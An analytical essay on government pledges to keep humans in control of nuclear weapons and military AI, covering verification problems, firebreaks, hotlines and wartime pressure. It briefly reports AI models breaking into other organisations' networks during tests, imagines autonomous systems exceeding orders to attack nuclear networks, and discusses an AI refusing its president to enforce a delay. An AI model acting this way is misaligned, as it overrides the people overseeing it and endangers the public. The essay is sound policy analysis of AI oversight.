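Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said they will keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents have reportedly extended the idea to all major military operations. Such promises are easy to keep in peacetime, but a government that is losing a war may be less willing to honor them.

### What governments have promised

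In August 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects the pledges, reports that the Trump administration made a similar commitment in May 2026.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but their agreement did not cover how a leader is informed or how forces carry out the order.

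Some of the other statements are even looser. Russia said in 2026 that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The British surveys about Estonia predate that statement and used Russia partly because it had made no such pledge. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Israel and North Korea are not on the list, and Horowitz expects North Korea to be among the states most tempted by automation.

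In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

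EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements about the incident channel don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a badly configured test, as Claude models did to other organisations, Washington might or might not have to report it.

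The newest promise is also the vaguest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding about military AI in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of it from him:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
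- AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These commitments are very different. The first would require a person to approve every shot that an AI system chooses. The third would allow a general to approve a campaign on Monday and let machines pick the targets for the rest of the week.

Neither government appears to have published an agreed text that would settle which version is right. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention an understanding about military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how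 the understanding will work. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the words leave out

| Promise | Order to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order | Warning and advice | Conventional strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered where "critical" | Not covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not covered |
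| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Presumably covered | Unclear | Not mentioned | "Major" ones, or perhaps all |

Even the first column is weaker than it looks. Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, left the last step to a few officers in a bunker, who may have done little more than follow a checklist. Russia could keep that system and truthfully say that humans control its nuclear weapons. A president who switched on the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed could argue that he had made the decision himself months earlier, when he chose the responses.

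The American defence department has a stricter definition, though it was written for weapons in general. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each specific target. A human who can only step in to stop the weapon is "on the loop". The nuclear-armed states haven't agreed on any definitions. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal meaning. The objection is fair, but it is also convenient for a state that wants to avoid restrictions.

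The larger gap is in the column on warning and advice. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks the most consequential risks may come from "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he separates nuclear command and control, meaning the authority to give orders, from the hardware and software used to exercise it. A pledge about the launch decision protects that authority, but AI can still change all the information and advice that reaches the person who holds it.

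The 2022 statement does mention "informing", and it promises human control as well as involvement. But without an agreed definition of control, a government could claim to have kept that promise if an analyst read an AI's assessment aloud to the president. If the assessment wrongly reported an attack, the president could order retaliation, and a human would still have made the decision.

Some conventional strikes hit things that nuclear forces need. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India struck infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. If an AI system picked such a target and an officer approved it along with 50 others, no nuclear pledge would apply, yet the strike could do more to start a nuclear war than anything the pledges forbid.

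### Why nobody can check

Cold War treaties limited objects that inspectors could count. So did New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026. Building an extra missile submarine in violation of it would have taken years and been hard to hide. An agreement to keep humans in control would be harder to verify, because a launcher that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't. The difference may be one line in a settings file, which a government could change minutes after the inspectors left.

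Inspectors could ask to read the software, but few governments would show a rival the code that runs their nuclear command, because a rival looking for violations would also find flaws to exploit. Inspectors who did read the code would have to trust that it was the code in use.

Even if they solved all that and confirmed that a person approves every strike, the person may add very little. If software recommended 10,000 targets, roughly the number American forces struck early in the Iran war, and was wrong about 5% of them, it would make 500 mistakes. If automation bias and haste led officers to reject only a tenth of those mistaken recommendations, they would still approve 450.

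A military could test whether its officers have meaningful control over an AI by inserting known errors into the AI's recommendations during exercises and counting how many the officers catch. If they catch 90%, their control is meaningful. A government might even show a rival the results, but it would have a strong incentive to pick its best officers and give them plenty of time. The test is more useful to the government's own defence minister, who can use it to check whether human review is making a difference.

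Rules about outward behaviour are easier to check than rules about who makes the decisions. China can see how close an American drone came to its ship, but not whether an officer or a program steered it there.

### Firebreaks, reviews and hotlines

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated the behaviour of American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, banned mock attacks, and set up yearly meetings for the two navies to discuss complaints. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It might set minimum distances between uncrewed craft and require them to signal what they are doing. Both navies would notice violations without having to reveal their software.

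In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) classifies the new US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She points out that the dialogue and channel aren't arms control, because they have no means of verification or enforcement. They could still prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war.

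AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes more specific rules proposed by two scholars who took part in a long-running US-China dialogue. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from attacking those systems autonomously and wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

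Jiang also suggests a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity, the other country might mistake the response for an attack. Officials could call quickly to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that they were still investigating. The record of the existing hotline isn't encouraging. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A new hotline wouldn't fix that by itself, but it might help if Beijing authorised a duty officer in advance to say only that an incident was under investigation.

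Kimball wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be a rule in targeting software that rejects any site on a list of nuclear command posts, or a physical barrier, such as a launch circuit that carries no current until somebody turns a key. The physical kind is harder to override because a software update cannot complete the circuit. A rival could inspect the key but could not prove that there was no second circuit.

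Other measures don't need a rival's agreement. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, recommends that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In a good review in 1979, reviewers might have asked why NORAD's test messages had the same format as real warnings, before a faulty chip turned a test message into a false warning.

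Williams thinks AI makes such reviews harder, because reviewers can no longer assume that a system will behave as designed or that engineers can test it adequately. She also says that people who build advanced AI mostly don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review every few years suits a radar, but a model that its supplier updates every month may change dozens of times between reviews.

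Planning for slower retaliation may do the most to keep humans in control. A promise that the president will decide can't be kept if missiles from a nearby submarine would land before he had time to. Kimball urges the nuclear powers to move away from planning for prompt retaliation. A president who intends to wait until after the explosions has hours to find out what happened, so it matters much less whether an AI misread a radar. But leaders would have to trust that enough of their forces and command links would survive, and the leaders of a country with few submarines may not.

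### Pressure in wartime

Sceptics expect states to abandon these agreements in a war, and there is a good precedent. In 1936 the leading naval powers, including the United States and Japan, agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Under the rule, submarines would have had to surface next to ships that might be armed, and sinking merchant ships was one of the best ways to beat an island nation.

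The countries fighting in Europe in the Second World War hardly used poison gas on the battlefield, though they had large stocks of it. Each side expected the other to retaliate with gas, and using it offered little lasting advantage. So some limits can survive a long and desperate war, especially when breaking them brings little gain.

A simple sum shows which kind of limit human control is. Let *g* be the amount by which removing human approval raises a government's chance of winning, *q* the chance that doing so causes an accident, and *L* the loss from the accident, measured in multiples of what the war is about. Removing the human pays if

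*g* > *q* × *L*

For the order to launch nuclear weapons, suppose *q* is 0.1% and *L* is 1,000. Automation would then be worthwhile only if *g* were more than 1, which is impossible, because even turning certain defeat into certain victory would make *g* exactly 1. No government should automate this order, whatever its enemy does, so a promise not to automate it hardly needs verifying.

For a swarm of conventional drones, suppose *q* is 10% but *L* is only 0.1, because the accident would sink a friendly ship or hit the wrong building. Removing the human is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than one percentage point. Both sides may well conclude that it does, and each will fear that the other has already removed the human.

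The drones might also hit something that starts a nuclear war. If there is a one in 10,000 chance of that, the same loss of 1,000 adds 0.1 to the right-hand side, and the required gain rises from one percentage point to 11. A commander who is losing ships is unlikely to give much thought to a chance that small. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the promise most governments have made, about launching nuclear weapons, is the one they most want to keep anyway. The limits that would need an agreement to sustain them are those on conventional operations, where governments have promised least and outsiders can check least.

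A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is less likely to hold for a government that expects to lose its nuclear forces in a first strike, because speed may seem worth almost any risk. In the cyber-weapon games, some teams whose nuclear command was vulnerable automated the launch or handed it to junior commanders. In the Hoover Institution's Taiwan game, by contrast, every group kept a human in the loop throughout.

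Competition is already discouraging restraint. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent insists that the understanding on military operations has "nothing to do with competition", which is more plausible for nuclear launches than for drones.

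The best reply to the sceptics is that both governments fear the same accident. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Unusually for rivals, each side wants the other's warning systems to work. Perry World House adds that negotiators have more time than the pace of AI suggests, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. It expects them to spend years working out how to use AI, and an agreement reached now would apply during that time. That seems right for nuclear command, where the Americans have been in no hurry, but less so for targeting, which armed forces have already changed a great deal.

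### Obedient machines and kept promises

Aligned AI would make some of these promises easier to keep. Sisson worries that an autonomous system might exceed its instructions and attack a nuclear network. An aligned system wouldn't, and an aligned drone ordered to stay 500 metres from Chinese ships would obey more reliably than a bored or angry pilot. But alignment wouldn't prevent an accident caused by bad data or hackers.

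Alignment would also make the remaining accidents harder to explain. Suppose that out of ten suspicious intrusions into a command network, five are deliberate and five are the work of systems acting against orders or by mistake. If alignment prevents four of the accidents, six intrusions remain, and only one is accidental. A government would have fewer accidents to explain, but if it called the hotline after every intrusion to say it was unintended, it would be telling the truth one time in six instead of half the time, and the other side would know that.

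Obedient AI would follow an order to abandon a government's limits as readily as an order to keep them. To take people out of a launch procedure today, a government has to rewrite orders, retrain crews and tell many officers, some of whom may object or talk to a journalist. With obedient machines, it could make the same change with one instruction that hardly anyone sees. Replacing human crews would also make it harder for a rival to learn that a promise had been broken, because fewer people could reveal it.

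A government worried about how it would behave under pressure could build in a three-day delay before a limit can be lifted. This might stop it from lifting the limit during a night of panic, but not over a year of defeats. If the AI enforces the delay, it has to put the president's earlier order above his present one, and nobody yet knows how to trust an AI to decide when to refuse its president. A lock controlled by a different part of the government would impose the delay without requiring the AI to disobey anyone.
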